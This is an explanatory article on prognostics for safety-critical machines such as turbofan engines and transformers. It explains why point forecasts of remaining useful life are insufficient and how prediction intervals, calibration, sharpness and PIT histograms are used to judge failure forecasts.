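# Uncertainty in failure prediction for safety-critical machines: calibration, sharpness and the use of prediction intervals

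## Prognostics and why a single predicted failure date is not enough

Prognostics is the branch of engineering that predicts when a machine or part will stop doing its job. The usual output is a remaining useful life (RUL), which is the time or number of operating cycles from now until failure. For an aircraft engine, one cycle is one flight, so an RUL of 50 means the engine should fail in about 50 flights.

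The oldest way to maintain a machine is to run it until something breaks and then repair it. This uses each part's full life and works well enough for light bulbs, but no airline can maintain a turbine this way. Operators of dangerous machinery have long preferred to replace parts after a fixed number of hours or flights, whatever their condition. Most of the parts they discard are still usable, and a part that wears unusually fast can still fail before its replacement date. Predictive maintenance uses sensor readings from each part to forecast its failure, so that the replacement date depends on the part's own condition.

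Two decades after the Pentagon's first memo on predictive maintenance, US government auditors found that the military services had pilot programs on some weapon systems but did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts, according to Defense News' *Predictive maintenance works. Why isn't the military using it more?* (2022).

### Remaining life as a threshold crossing

Before anyone can predict a failure, someone has to say what counts as one. The standard device is a health state that falls as damage builds up, together with a threshold below which the part no longer does its job. Sankararaman and Goebel (2015), in *Uncertainty in Prognostics and Systems Health Management*, work through a very simple case. Call the health after k cycles x(k), and let each cycle change it by the rule

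x(k+1) = a · x(k) + b,

where a stands for the load on the part and b for a parameter of the degradation model. With a threshold l, the RUL is the smallest n for which x(n) < l, that is, the first cycle at which health drops below the threshold.

As an invented example, suppose health starts at 1, b is 0 and a is 0.98, so that the part loses 2% of its current health every cycle, and the threshold is 0.37. Health is 0.372 after 49 cycles and 0.364 after 50, so the RUL is 50. A slightly heavier load, with a at 0.975, moves failure to cycle 40, and a load lighter by the same amount, with a at 0.985, moves it to cycle 66. Equal changes in the load therefore make failure either ten cycles earlier or sixteen cycles later.

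Despite this lopsidedness, forecasters often assume that the RUL follows a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. Sankararaman and Goebel call that an error. They show that the RUL is not normally distributed even in this linear model, where today's health is the only unknown and the uncertainty about it is normally distributed. The analyst has to calculate the RUL's distribution rather than choose it in advance.

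### The simulated engines behind most of the evidence

Training a model to relate sensor readings to remaining life requires run-to-failure records, which are sensor histories of units from entry into service until failure. Safety-critical industries have few of these because their maintenance is meant to prevent failures. A part removed before it fails leaves only a censored record, which shows that the part would have lasted longer but not how much longer. Manufacturers are also reluctant to publish the failures they do have. Much of the research therefore relies on simulation, above all on C-MAPSS (Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation), a set of simulated turbofan engine histories that NASA released in 2008.

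Each simulated engine starts with some ordinary wear, the amount unknown to the user, and develops a fault at some point in its life. *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation* (Saxena, Goebel and colleagues, 2008) models the fault as a loss of airflow and efficiency in the affected part of the engine, which grows exponentially at a random rate below an upper limit. The records hold one snapshot per flight, consisting of three operational settings and 21 sensor readings, with noise added. Training engines run to failure, but the test engines' records stop some time earlier, and the task is to predict how many cycles remained. NASA supplies the true numbers.

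The data come in four subsets of unequal difficulty. The counts below come from *Remaining Useful Life Estimation for Aircraft Engines with Risk-Aware Prediction Intervals* (Robinson, 2026). NASA's catalog entry, *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data*, has the two FD004 counts swapped.

| Subset | Operating conditions | Fault modes | Training engines | Test engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 1 | 1 (compressor) | 100 | 100 |
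| FD002 | 6 | 1 (compressor) | 260 | 259 |
| FD003 | 1 | 2 (compressor, fan) | 100 | 100 |
| FD004 | 6 | 2 (compressor, fan) | 249 | 248 |
| Total | | | 709 | 707 |

A young engine gives hardly any sign of when it will fail, so researchers usually cap the RUL label at 125 cycles, which affects how to read many results on these engines. Robinson sets the label to min(125, F − t), where t is the current cycle and F the cycle of failure. An engine with 200 cycles left and one with 130 left are both labelled 125, and the label starts to fall only when 125 cycles remain. Cheng and Miao (2026), in *CruiseBench*, explain that the cap makes training concentrate on late life, where degradation is clearer.

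Capping the remaining-life labels is reasonable for training, but it causes a problem if the evaluator caps the test labels too. A forecast of "between 115 and 130 cycles" then counts as correct for an engine that has 200 cycles left, so a good score on young engines is mainly evidence that the model can recognize a healthy engine.

*Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset under Real Flight Conditions for Prognostics and Diagnostics* (Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) introduces a successor to C-MAPSS that addresses two of its other limits. The original represents flight by six snapshots from a standard cruise phase. It also starts each fault without regard to how hard the engine has worked, so a model can learn to track a fault but not to predict when it will begin. The successor, N-CMAPSS, feeds flights recorded on a commercial jet, including climb and descent, into the same simulator,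 and a fault can begin once a component has absorbed a certain amount of energy. It covers 128 engines in eight sets, with seven failure modes. The onset of a fault now depends on how the engine is used. Among three engines in one set, the one on long flights began to degrade abnormally after 19 flights, the one on medium flights after 24 and the one on short flights after 36.

N-CMAPSS also shows that "failure" need not mean breakage. An engine reaches the end of its life when its health index, the smallest of four operating margins (three for airflow stability and one for exhaust temperature), hits zero. The simulation represents maintenance between flights with random noise, which occasionally lets health recover a little, so it matters that the RUL refers to the first time the index reaches zero.

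Even so, these engines age much faster than real ones, whose full lives run to thousands of cycles. Researchers have also not settled on one way to use the data. Cheng and Miao list studies that cap the N-CMAPSS label at 65 cycles, at 120 or not at all, and they use caps between 28 and 43 themselves, depending on the set. They warn against ranking results from such different procedures together.

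### Where the uncertainty comes from

Even with plenty of data on other engines, we remain uncertain about any particular engine. Sankararaman and Goebel, who both worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, trace that uncertainty to four sources, and the small model above can represent each of them.

The calculation starts from the *present state*, x(0), which engineers infer from noisy sensors. Better sensors or better filtering of their signals would reduce the uncertainty in this estimate.

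The next source of uncertainty is the *future load*, a, which depends on future routes, weather and how crews will fly. Sankararaman and Goebel regard this as the most important source. In an earlier paper, *Why is the Remaining Useful Life Prediction Uncertain?* (2013), they argued that if future loads and conditions were certain, the true RUL would be certain too, and only the difficulty of estimating it would remain. The invented example gives their view some support, since a change of half a percentage point in the rate of wear moved the failure date from 50 to 40 or 66.

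The *model* may be wrong. Wear may not follow a straight-line rule, b may have the wrong value, and the part may stop working above or below the threshold. The last source of uncertainty is the *prediction method*, which combines all the others into one result. This is typically done by running the model many times with randomly drawn inputs, and a limited number of runs gives only an approximate result. That result is a predictive distribution, meaning the probabilities that the forecast gives to all possible failure times of one unit.

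Much of the literature also divides uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty, in Robinson's wording, stems from "inherent process variability and measurement noise". Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, sparse data or an inadequate model. The usual explanation is that more data would reduce only the epistemic part.

Sankararaman and Goebel accept that division for laboratory tests but object to applying it to a single machine in service. In their laboratory example, ten nominally identical specimens fail at times between 85 and 120, with a mean of 100.1 and a standard deviation of 9.87. Testing more specimens would reduce doubt about the true mean, but it would not remove the scatter, which reflects real differences among specimens. An engine in service, however, is in one definite state, although nobody knows which, and variation among other engines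 is not a property of that engine. A probability for its condition or remaining life can therefore only express what the analyst knows, so it is a Bayesian probability, meaning a degree of belief rather than a frequency.

The objection is most convincing for the engine's present state. It seems weaker for the future, since gusts and routes vary from flight to flight in a way most people would call random. Sankararaman and Goebel answer that the analyst still has to assume the statistics of future loads from experience, so this part is subjective too. The two schemes also differ on sensor noise, which Robinson counts as aleatoric even though a better sensor would reduce it. For someone using the forecast, the labels probably matter less than whether it includes all four sources of uncertainty. An operator with a fleet can still count how often the forecasts came true, whatever a probability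 means for one engine.

### Two engines with the same forecast

Safety decisions depend on risk, which combines the probability of a harmful event with its consequences. Sankararaman and Goebel point out that an analyst can quantify the consequences by adding up the losses, but estimating the probability requires a full account of the uncertainty. A point forecast, which gives a single predicted failure time, does not include that probability.

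For example, a model might predict that two engines, A and B, will each last 50 more cycles, with a standard deviation of 5 cycles for A and 20 for B. Despite the warning above, this example assumes a normal distribution for both because it makes the arithmetic easy. If the next opportunity to replace either engine is 30 cycles away, the probability of failure before then is about 3 in 100,000 for A and 16 in 100 for B. If a failure in service costs $5 million, the expected loss is roughly $160 for A and $790,000 for B. The expected loss for B is about five thousand times that for A, even though the point forecast and the cost of failure are the same.

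A safety margin does not solve this problem. Robinson reports that many operational systems still rely on fixed margins or rules of thumb. Subtracting such a margin, say 20 cycles, from both forecasts gives 30 cycles for both engines. This is the case just computed, and it is very conservative for A and far too risky for B.

It would also be a mistake to treat a wide spread as a danger signal in itself. By cycle 60 the order has reversed, and A has failed with probability 98% against 69% for B. What a planner needs is the chance of failure by each date under consideration, with most attention to the early dates, since a late replacement usually costs far more than an early one. (B also shows what is wrong with the bell curve, which gives a probability of 0.6% to the engine having failed before the forecast was made.)

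The usual way to report the spread is a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the unit's actual failure time with a stated probability, called the nominal level. At a nominal level of 90%, the interval for A runs from about 42 to 58 cycles and the interval for B from about 17 to 83. Coverage is the share of actual outcomes that fall inside their intervals, and it can be measured only after enough engines have failed. One engine is not enough to judge the intervals, because if A fails at cycle 40, that may be one of the 10% of outcomes expected to fall outside them.

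A method's 90% intervals should contain about 636 of the 707 failures in the C-MAPSS test engines. Robinson's 90% intervals covered 88 to 92% of failures across the four subsets, and chance could easily produce that deviation in groups of 100 to 259 engines. Coverage is easy to achieve on its own, since an interval from zero to a thousand cycles would contain every one of these failures, but such an interval is too wide to be useful. A useful interval must be both calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies, and sharp, meaning that it is narrow.

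### What published models report

*Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026) reviews 212 studies of models that combine machine learning with physical knowledge, such as laws of crack growth or battery aging. The "vast majority" of these models predict only a single value, with no interval or other calibrated statement of confidence. The review contrasts this with an earlier survey's conclusion that single-point estimates are "usually considered meaningless" for industrial applications.

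About half of the 212 studies concern lithium-ion batteries and bearings, and the review leaves out models that learn from data alone, so its finding may not apply to all of prognostics. Robinson's survey of the wider literature reaches a similar conclusion, however. It found that few applications use uncertainty estimates, and that even researchers often check the quality of these estimates only superficially.

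Braun and colleagues also found that none of the studies they reviewed connected its gain in accuracy to better maintenance decisions or lower costs, and none demonstrated a model in operation. They place the field at an early stage of technological readiness, with mostly laboratory data and offline tests.

According to the review, physical knowledge can narrow these models' forecasts by ruling out impossible failure times, which helps as long as the physics holds. When a machine moves into conditions that the built-in physics does not describe, the same constraints may keep the forecast narrow but centre it on the wrong time, a risk specific to these models. In the reviewers' view, researchers have not yet studied either effect enough.

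## What a prediction interval states, and how it differs from confidence, credible and tolerance intervals

From one set of test results, a statistician can calculate several 95% intervals that differ greatly in width because they concern different quantities: the failure time of one unit, the average life of all units, or the life that nearly all units exceed. Luko and Brown, in an overview for the standards body ASTM, write that statistical intervals are "not generally well understood" and advise choosing an interval by its purpose.

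### Four intervals from ten lifetimes

Sankararaman and Goebel's ten laboratory specimens failed at 100, 105, 98, 110, 92, 97, 85, 120, 93 and 101. They give no unit of time, so we call the units cycles here. The sample mean x̄ is 100.1, the sample standard deviation s is 9.87 and the number of specimens n is 10. Sankararaman and Goebel reject the normal distribution for remaining life, but they assume it for these test lifetimes because it gives simple formulas. The true mean μ and standard deviation σ are unknown.

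| Interval (95%) | What it concerns | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | Mean life μ | x̄ ± t · s/√n | 93.0 to 107.2 |
| Credible interval | Mean life μ | Depends on the prior | 93.0 to 107.2 with a prior proportional to 1/σ |
| Prediction interval | Life of the next unit | x̄ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n) | 76.7 to 123.5 |
| Lower tolerance bound | Life that 99% of units exceed | x̄ − k · s | 60.8 |

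The factor t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and equals 2.262 here. The normal distribution would give 1.96, which is too small because ten specimens give only a rough estimate of σ. Sankararaman and Goebel state the formula with t, but the confidence interval they print, 93.98 to 106.22, uses 1.96. Intervals calculated with 1.96 from ten specimens contain the true mean about 92% of the time.

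The 95% of a *confidence interval* is the share of intervals that would contain μ if a laboratory tested many fresh sets of ten specimens and calculated an interval from each. Because μ is a fixed number and only the interval varies from sample to sample, the 95% does not mean that μ has a 95% probability of lying between 93.0 and 107.2.

A *credible interval* does allow that statement. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which expresses beliefs about μ and σ before the test, and uses Bayes' theorem to update it with the ten lifetimes. The interval contains 95% of the updated probability. A prior proportional to 1/σ gives the same numbers as the confidence interval. Sankararaman and Goebel use a flat prior for both μ and σ, which gives a slightly wider interval, 92.5 to 107.7.

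A *prediction interval* is a range meant to contain a value that nobody has observed yet. Let X be the sample, Y the future value and 1 − α the nominal level. In *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020) call a method exact if Pr[Y ∈ PI(X)] = 1 − α for every possible value of the parameters, where both X and Y are random. They trace the term to the statistician Frank Proschan, who proposed it in 1953 because "confidence interval" generally refers to population parameters.

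In the prediction formula, the 1 under the root represents the scatter of the next unit, and the 1/n represents the error in the estimated mean. More testing reduces only the 1/n. The formula for the confidence interval for the mean has only the 1/n under the root, so the prediction interval is √(n + 1) times as wide, or 3.3 times for ten specimens. *Statistical Intervals Part 2*, by Luko and Neubauer, gives an example of 22 adhesion tests on alloy specimens, with a mean of 13.71 and a standard deviation of 3.55. The 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from 12.14 to 15.28, and the 95% prediction interval for the twenty-third test runs from about 6.2 to 21.3.

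A prediction interval's 95% coverage is also an average over possible samples, so an unlucky sample can give an interval that contains far fewer than 95% of future units. For the ten lifetimes, Sankararaman and Goebel calculate a 95% confidence interval for σ of 6.79 to 18.02. If the estimated mean is right, the prediction interval of 76.7 to 123.5 will contain only about 81% of future lifetimes if σ is 18, and nearly all of them if σ is 6.8.

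A *tolerance interval* should contain a stated percentage of the population, with a stated level of confidence that allows for an unrepresentative sample. *Normal Tolerance Interval Procedures in the tolerance Package* (Young, 2016) gives k = 3.981 for a lower bound that 99% of units should exceed, with 95% confidence, after ten tests. This puts the bound at 60.8 cycles. For twenty tests, k falls to 3.295, which would raise the bound to 67.6 cycles if the mean and standard deviation stayed the same.

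### Intervals for a unit already in service

The intervals above apply to a new unit. A unit that has already run for 95 cycles can no longer fail at 85, so its interval has to take its survival into account. If F(t) is the probability that a new unit fails by time t, a unit that has survived to age a fails by t with probability

F(t | a) = (F(t) − F(a)) / (1 − F(a)).

If we treat the estimated mean and standard deviation as exact, for simplicity, the 90% prediction interval for total life at an age of 95 cycles is about 96 to 118 cycles. The 90% prediction interval for remaining life is then about 1 to 23 cycles.

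Hong, Meeker and McCalley (2009), in *Prediction of remaining life of power transformers*, apply this formula to an energy company's high-voltage transformers. Of the 710 transformers in their data, only 62 had failed. They fitted Weibull distributions, a standard family for lifetimes, to groups of similar transformers. Young transformers in the same group have similar intervals. For a transformer that has reached the age at which its group tends to fail, the interval starts almost at the present and can be short, which indicates a high risk. As they finished the work, they learned that one such transformer had just failed, but a single failure is weak evidence for the method.

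### Whether remaining life calls for a confidence interval

Barry-Straume, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification Methodologies for Predicting Turbine Gas Temperature Degradation*, recommend prediction intervals for turbine temperature but confidence intervals for RUL. (They tested their methods on temperature and did not build an RUL forecast.) Their argument has these steps:

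1. RUL forecasts depend on underlying degradation parameters, such as the rate of wear.
2. A confidence interval for those parameters shows whether wear is faster or slower than expected on average.
3. Long-horizon decisions, such as part replacements and overhaul schedules, depend on population averages.
4. An interval for the mean or median RUL is therefore more informative than an interval for a single unit.

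Step 1 is true, but a planner who knew the average rate of wear perfectly would still not know when a given engine will fail. The argument depends on step 3. Population averages matter when a manufacturer compares two designs or estimates costs over decades, but the decision to replace a part on a particular engine depends on when that part will fail. Barry-Straume and colleagues define RUL as the time until "the engine (or a component of the engine)" no longer meets its requirements, which is a property of one machine. They prefer prediction intervals for temperature because operators need a range for the reading they will observe, and the same reason applies to a failure time.

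Sankararaman and Goebel argue that a forecast made in service concerns one machine and guides choices such as how to route its next mission. They call variability across specimens "spurious" in this setting. They also warn against carrying over the habit, from parameter estimation, of preferring the estimate with the least variance. The variance of remaining useful life reflects real uncertainty about the future, so an analyst should not shrink it artificially.

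Their conclusion supports a prediction interval, but "spurious" seems too strong. How other units failed is evidence about this one, and sometimes nearly the only evidence available. Hong and colleagues' model used no sensor readings, only the age and type of each transformer and the history of the fleet.

A planner who mistakes the narrower interval, 93 to 107, for the range in which one engine will fail might schedule its replacement at cycle 93. The engine would then have about a one in four chance of failing before it is replaced. Of the ten specimens, two failed before cycle 93 and one failed at it.

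More data makes this mistake worse. With a thousand specimens and the same mean and standard deviation, the confidence interval would narrow to 99.5–100.7 cycles. Only about 5% of units would fail within it, and nearly half would fail before its lower limit. The prediction interval would still run from about 81 to 119 cycles.

The gap between the two intervals closes when the quantity of interest is an average over many future units. For the mean life of the next m units, the prediction interval is

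x̄ ± t · s · √(1/m + 1/n).

The interval for the average of m future units is the ordinary prediction interval when m = 1, and it approaches the confidence interval as m grows. When m = 100, it runs from 92.7 to 107.5, so following the recommendation of Barry-Straume and colleagues does little harm here.

Fleet planning often needs a prediction interval because budgets depend on how many units will fail in a given period. Hong and colleagues calculated such intervals for the number of failures among 648 transformers over ten years, to help the company plan capital spending. According to *Constructing Prediction Intervals Using the Likelihood Ratio Statistic* (2021), manufacturers do the same for warranty claims so that they hold enough cash and spare parts.

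| Decision | Unknown quantity | Suitable interval |
|---|---|---|
| Does a new design last longer on average? | Mean life of each design | Confidence or credible interval |
| How many spares will the fleet need? | Number of failures in the period | Prediction interval for that number |
| Can this engine make 30 more flights? | Failure time of this engine | Lower prediction bound |
| What life limit should apply to every part of a type? | Life that nearly all parts exceed | Lower tolerance bound |

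A confidence interval can still be useful for a single unit if it is for the unit's probability of failure. *Statistical Analysis of Modern Reliability Data* (2019) gives a confidence interval for the probability that a unit fails within the next s units of time and a prediction interval for its remaining life. If a unit's risk of failure within 30 flights is estimated at 2%, a confidence interval from 0.5% to 8% shows the operator how uncertain that estimate is.

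### What 90% means for an engine that fails once

Engine A in the earlier example had a 90% prediction interval of 42 to 58 cycles, but we cannot tell from its single failure whether 90% was a more accurate probability than 80%.

On the frequency reading, 90% describes the method that produced the interval. If engineers apply the method to many engines, about nine in ten intervals will contain the failure time. This reading does not determine which group of engines is the right one to count for engine A. A belongs to the group of all engines of its type, but also to the group that flies short routes and the group with worn compressors. The method's intervals may contain the failure time for 90% of the engines in one group and 70% in another.

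On the degree-of-belief reading, the 90% applies to engine A itself and measures how strongly the analyst expects it to fail between cycles 42 and 58, given the evidence. An analyst who holds that belief should regard odds of nine to one as fair. This reading avoids having to choose a group, but sincere and consistent beliefs can still be badly wrong. If an analyst's 90% intervals contain the failure time only 60% of the time, they are a poor guide to maintenance.

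Calibration connects the two readings. If about nine in ten of the analyst's past 90% intervals contained the failure time, the operator has a reason to treat the 90% on the next interval as a frequency too, provided the next engine resembles the earlier ones.

Tian and colleagues prove that Bayesian prediction bounds based on the 1/σ prior have exactly their nominal coverage for a family of distributions that includes the normal, lognormal and Weibull. The proof assumes that the chosen distribution is correct and that the test ran until every specimen, or a number fixed beforehand, had failed. With other priors, the coverage is only approximately nominal. For example, with Sankararaman and Goebel's flat prior, the 95% prediction interval calculated from the ten lifetimes is 74.8 to 125.4, and intervals calculated this way contain the next unit's lifetime about 96% of the time.

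Two calibrated forecasters can give the same engine very different probabilities of failure. Suppose ten engines in a fleet of 100 will fail within 30 flights. A forecaster who knows only the fleet's record gives every engine a 10% chance of failure. Another, who has sensor data, gives 20 worn engines a 40% chance and the other 80 a 2.5% chance. If eight of the worn engines and two of the others fail, both forecasters are calibrated. The operator should prefer the forecast based on sensor data, because it shows which engines to inspect.

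### One-sided bounds

Replacing a unit too late is usually far worse than replacing it too early, so often only the *lower bound* of the interval is useful for safety. The lower bound is a time that the unit will outlast with a stated probability. A failure before it is a lower-tail violation.

For normally distributed lifetimes, the lower prediction bound is x̄ − t · s · √(1 + 1/n), where t is now chosen so that all of the permitted error is on the early side. At 95%, t is 1.833 and the bound for the ten lifetimes is 81.1 cycles. This is also the lower limit of the two-sided 90% interval, 81.1 to 119.1 cycles, which leaves 5% on each side.

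The conversion fails if the probability outside the interval is not split equally between the two sides. An interval with 9% of the probability before it and 1% after it is still a 90% interval, but it would begin at about cycle 85, and nearly twice as many units would fail before it as with an equal split. Anyone who plans to use the early end of an interval therefore needs to know how much probability lies before it.

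Overall coverage can also hide errors that all run in one direction. *Residual lifetime prediction for heterogeneous degradation data by Bayesian semi-parametric method* (2025) lists 95% prediction intervals from two methods for twelve units, next to their true remaining lives. All 24 intervals contain the true value, but every unit failed before the median of both forecasts. If the forecasts were calibrated, about half of the units would be expected to fail after the median. Twelve units that share one fitted model are limited evidence, but the pattern is hard to dismiss. No unit failed before either of its lower bounds, mainly because those bounds were close to zero, and bounds that low give an operator little reason to keep a unit running.

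The lower bound of a prediction interval can be useful even when the upper bound is doubtful. In *Applications of the Fractional-Random-Weight Bootstrap* (2018), the upper bounds of the prediction intervals for some transformers were probably too optimistic because they relied on extrapolation. The lower bounds still gave a useful ranking of the transformers most likely to fail soon.

High-risk decisions need a level above 95%, where the choice of method matters more. The plug-in method, a common shortcut, treats the estimated mean and standard deviation as the true values. For the ten lifetimes, it gives a 99% lower bound of 77.1 cycles. Because it ignores the error in both estimates, 2.7% of units would fail before bounds calculated this way, nearly three times the stated 1%. Tian and colleagues report that the plug-in error generally shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so it matters most when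 failures are few, as they usually are in safety-critical industries.

The correct 99% prediction bound is 70.9 cycles. If an operator ran 100 units to that age, about one should fail, averaged over all the samples of ten that the laboratory might have tested. The tolerance bound of 60.8 cycles is about ten cycles earlier because it must hold for 95% of those samples.

All three bounds lie well below 85 cycles, the shortest life in the test, so they rely on the normal curve to describe lifetimes shorter than any observed. Without assuming a distribution, an analyst can say only that the next unit is equally likely to take any of the eleven places when its lifetime is ranked with the ten tested. It has a 10 in 11 chance of outlasting the shortest-lived of the ten, which makes 85 cycles a 91% lower prediction bound. A manufacturer would have to run 99 units to failure for the shortest life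 to be a 99% prediction bound, and 299 to be 95% confident that at least 99% of all units would outlast the shortest-lived one tested.

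## Calibration and sharpness

An interval method is calibrated at its nominal level if its long-run coverage equals that level. A predictive distribution gives an interval for every level, and its coverage can be right at one level and wrong at another. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) gives an example from forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm in the US Pacific Northwest. A standard time-series model's 90% intervals covered 90.4% of the outcomes, but its 50% intervals covered 55.6%.

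### Checking every level at once

The usual check on a whole distribution is the probability integral transform (PIT). The PIT value of a failure is the forecast probability that the unit would fail by the time it actually did. This is F(y), where F is the cumulative predictive distribution and y is the failure time. Engines A and B from the earlier example have normal forecasts with a mean of 50 cycles and standard deviations of 5 and 20 cycles. If both fail at cycle 45, the PIT value is 0.16 for A and 0.40 for B.

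If y really is a random draw from a continuous distribution F, then for every u between 0 and 1

Pr[F(y) ≤ u] = Pr[y ≤ F⁻¹(u)] = u.

PIT values from correct forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat apart from chance variation. Forecasts with evenly spread PIT values are called probabilistically calibrated. According to *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026), this property gives every interval bounded by forecast quantiles its nominal coverage. In a histogram with twenty bins, the middle eighteen hold the outcomes that fell inside their central 90% intervals. The leftmost bin holds the failures that came before the 95% lower bound, so it is the first one to check for safety.

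| Shape of the histogram | Usual cause | Effect on the lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hump in the middle | Distributions too wide | Too early, so parts lose useful life |
| U shape | Distributions too narrow | Too late, so more units fail before it than stated |
| Highest on the left | Units fail earlier than forecast | Too late |
| Highest on the right | Units fail later than forecast | Too early |

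Small test sets make these shapes hard to see. With 100 engines and twenty bins, each bin should hold five engines on average, but counts from one to nine are not unusual. Gneiting and colleagues consider a plot of the cumulative distribution of PIT values adequate for small samples.

Forecasts built from simulation runs can fail this check even when the simulation is perfect. As with the ten laboratory specimens, the real failure comes before the earliest of ten runs 1 time in 11, but a forecast that takes the runs at face value gives such a failure zero probability. Resin and colleagues show that forecasts of this kind are right on average over many forecasts but not probabilistically calibrated.

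Auto-calibration is a stricter definition. It requires that, among all units given the same predictive distribution, the failure times follow that distribution. Resin and colleagues call this the strongest notion of calibration that refers only to forecasts and outcomes. It is very difficult, perhaps impossible, to check for continuous outcomes such as failure times, because a model may never issue exactly the same distribution twice.

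### Sharpness

Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are. It depends only on the forecasts, so an analyst can measure it before any engine fails. A forecast that an engine will fail at exactly cycle 50 is perfectly sharp but almost certainly wrong, so sharpness alone is not enough to judge a forecast.

Gneiting and colleagues used a simulation to show that calibration is not enough either. Each of 10,000 rounds starts with a random number μ from N(0, 1), which stands for everything a forecaster could know at the time. The outcome then comes from N(μ, 1). Four forecasters compete:

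| Forecaster | Forecast | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | The true distribution, N(μ, 1) | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Climatological | The long-run distribution, whatever μ is | 90.7% | 4.65 |
| Unfocused | Half the true distribution, half a copy shifted up or down by 1 | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Hamill's | One of three faulty forecasts, chosen at random | 89.5% | 3.62 |

The probability integral transform (PIT) histograms of all four forecasters look flat. The climatological forecaster, which uses only the historical record, is perfectly calibrated, but its intervals are 41% wider than necessary. Hamill's forecaster, named after the meteorologist who devised the example, is miscalibrated, but too slightly for the histogram to show it.

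Gneiting and colleagues recommend maximizing the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration. Their *sharpness principle* is the conjecture that this goal is equivalent to finding the ideal forecast. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still gives this recommendation as the aim of probabilistic forecasting.

Following the recommendation produced a clear ranking of three methods at the wind farm. Over 5,136 forecasts, the 90% intervals of all three covered between 88.4% and 90.4% of outcomes, so coverage hardly distinguished them. The average interval width was 7.51 metres per second for a method based on the latest wind speed, 6.55 for the time-series model and 5.31 for a model that also used readings from two nearby weather stations. The last method's intervals were narrower partly because their coverage was the lowest. Widening them by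 about 5% would probably have corrected this, and they would still have been the narrowest.

### A fleet with two duties

Suppose half of a fleet has harsh duty, with lives in cycles distributed N(60, 5), and the other half has mild duty, with lives distributed N(120, 5). One forecaster knows each engine's duty. Another ignores duty and gives every engine the distribution for the whole fleet. The lower limit of this second forecaster's 90% interval is the age by which 5% of the fleet has failed. Practically all of these are harsh-duty engines, so this is the age by which 10% of the harsh-duty engines have failed, 60 − 1.28 × 5 = 53.6 cycles. By the same reasoning, the upper limit is 126.4 cycles.

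| | Ignores duty | Knows duty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% interval, harsh duty | 53.6 to 126.4 | 51.8 to 68.2 |
| 90% interval, mild duty | 53.6 to 126.4 | 111.8 to 128.2 |
| Width | 72.8 | 16.4 |
| Coverage within each group | 90% | 90% |
| Harsh-duty engines failing before the lower bound | 10% | 5% |
| Mild-duty engines failing before the lower bound | almost none | 5% |

Coverage does not distinguish the two forecasters, even if an evaluator calculates it for each duty. The wide interval misses 10% of the harsh-duty engines because they fail before its lower bound, and 10% of the mild-duty engines because they outlast its upper bound. Harsh-duty engines therefore fail before the lower bound at twice the nominal rate of 5%, and an evaluator would find this only by counting early and late misses separately within each group.

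The pooled PIT histogram is also flat. PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 for harsh-duty engines and between 0.5 and 1 for mild-duty engines, so a separate histogram for each duty would show the miscalibration. The forecast is auto-calibrated too, because every engine receives the same distribution and the fleet as a whole follows it.

If the operator replaces each engine at its lower bound, 5% of the fleet fails before replacement, whether or not the forecast accounts for duty. If the forecast ignores duty, the operator replaces the mild-duty engines at 53.6 cycles, with more than half of their life unused. If it accounts for duty, the mild-duty engines can run to 111.8 cycles, while the harsh-duty engines are replaced about two cycles earlier than before. Average use per engine rises from about 54 cycles to 82 at the same overall risk, and the risk no longer falls entirely on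 the harsh-duty engines.

### Five methods on real turbine temperatures

The true distribution behind real engine data is rarely known, so evaluators have to judge coverage and width together. Barry-Straume and colleagues did this with Rolls-Royce's health-monitoring records, predicting turbine gas temperature from three shaft speeds and two compressor pressures. They used 122 engines for training and validation and 6 for testing. Rolls-Royce co-sponsored the work and employed four of the researchers.

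The study compared five ways of putting a 95% interval around a neural network's prediction. Monte Carlo dropout repeats the prediction with random parts of the network switched off. The method labelled "bootstrap" is an ensemble of ten networks trained on the same data from different random starts. The method labelled "delta" gives every prediction an interval of the same width, based on errors on held-out data. In lower–upper bound estimation (LUBE), the network outputs the two limits directly, and in mean–variance estimation (MVE), it outputs a mean and a variance. The table gives coverage, then average interval width in °C.

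| Method | All phases | Takeoff | Climb | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96%, 70.6 | 53%, 19.3 | 100%, 63.5 | 100%, 46.8 |
| Ensemble ("bootstrap") | 35%, 6.8 | 26%, 4.6 | 35%, 6.8 | 56%, 8.5 |
| Constant width ("delta") | 94%, 32.2 | 100%, 37.4 | 99%, 37.9 | 100%, 37.9 |
| LUBE | 98%, 39.7 | 100%, 41.5 | 99%, 43.0 | 100%, 43.3 |
| MVE | 96%, 37.1 | 100%, 64.8 | 99%, 44.5 | 100%, 33.5 |

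Dropout and MVE both have 96% overall coverage, but dropout's intervals are almost twice as wide. They also contained only 53% of takeoff temperatures, a serious failure that the overall figure doesn't show. Pooled coverage can easily stay high when a short phase is poorly covered. If a tenth of the readings came from takeoff, 53% coverage there and 100% elsewhere would average to 95%.

The ensemble's intervals are by far the sharpest of the five methods, but also the worst. They extend only 3.4 °C on either side of the prediction, while the average error, though the smallest of the five, is 6.1 °C. If the errors are roughly normal, their reported mean and spread imply that intervals about 29 °C wide would have covered 95% of the temperatures. The same calculation gives 35% coverage for the actual width, which matches the reported figure. The ensemble's predictions may well be the most informative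 of the five, even though its intervals leave out most of the error.

Coverage close to 100% is also a fault in a 95% interval. In cruise, the constant-width method's errors were small enough that intervals about 19 °C wide should have sufficed, assuming roughly normal errors, but the actual intervals were twice as wide. Barry-Straume and colleagues suggest that intervals may need separate calibration for each flight phase.

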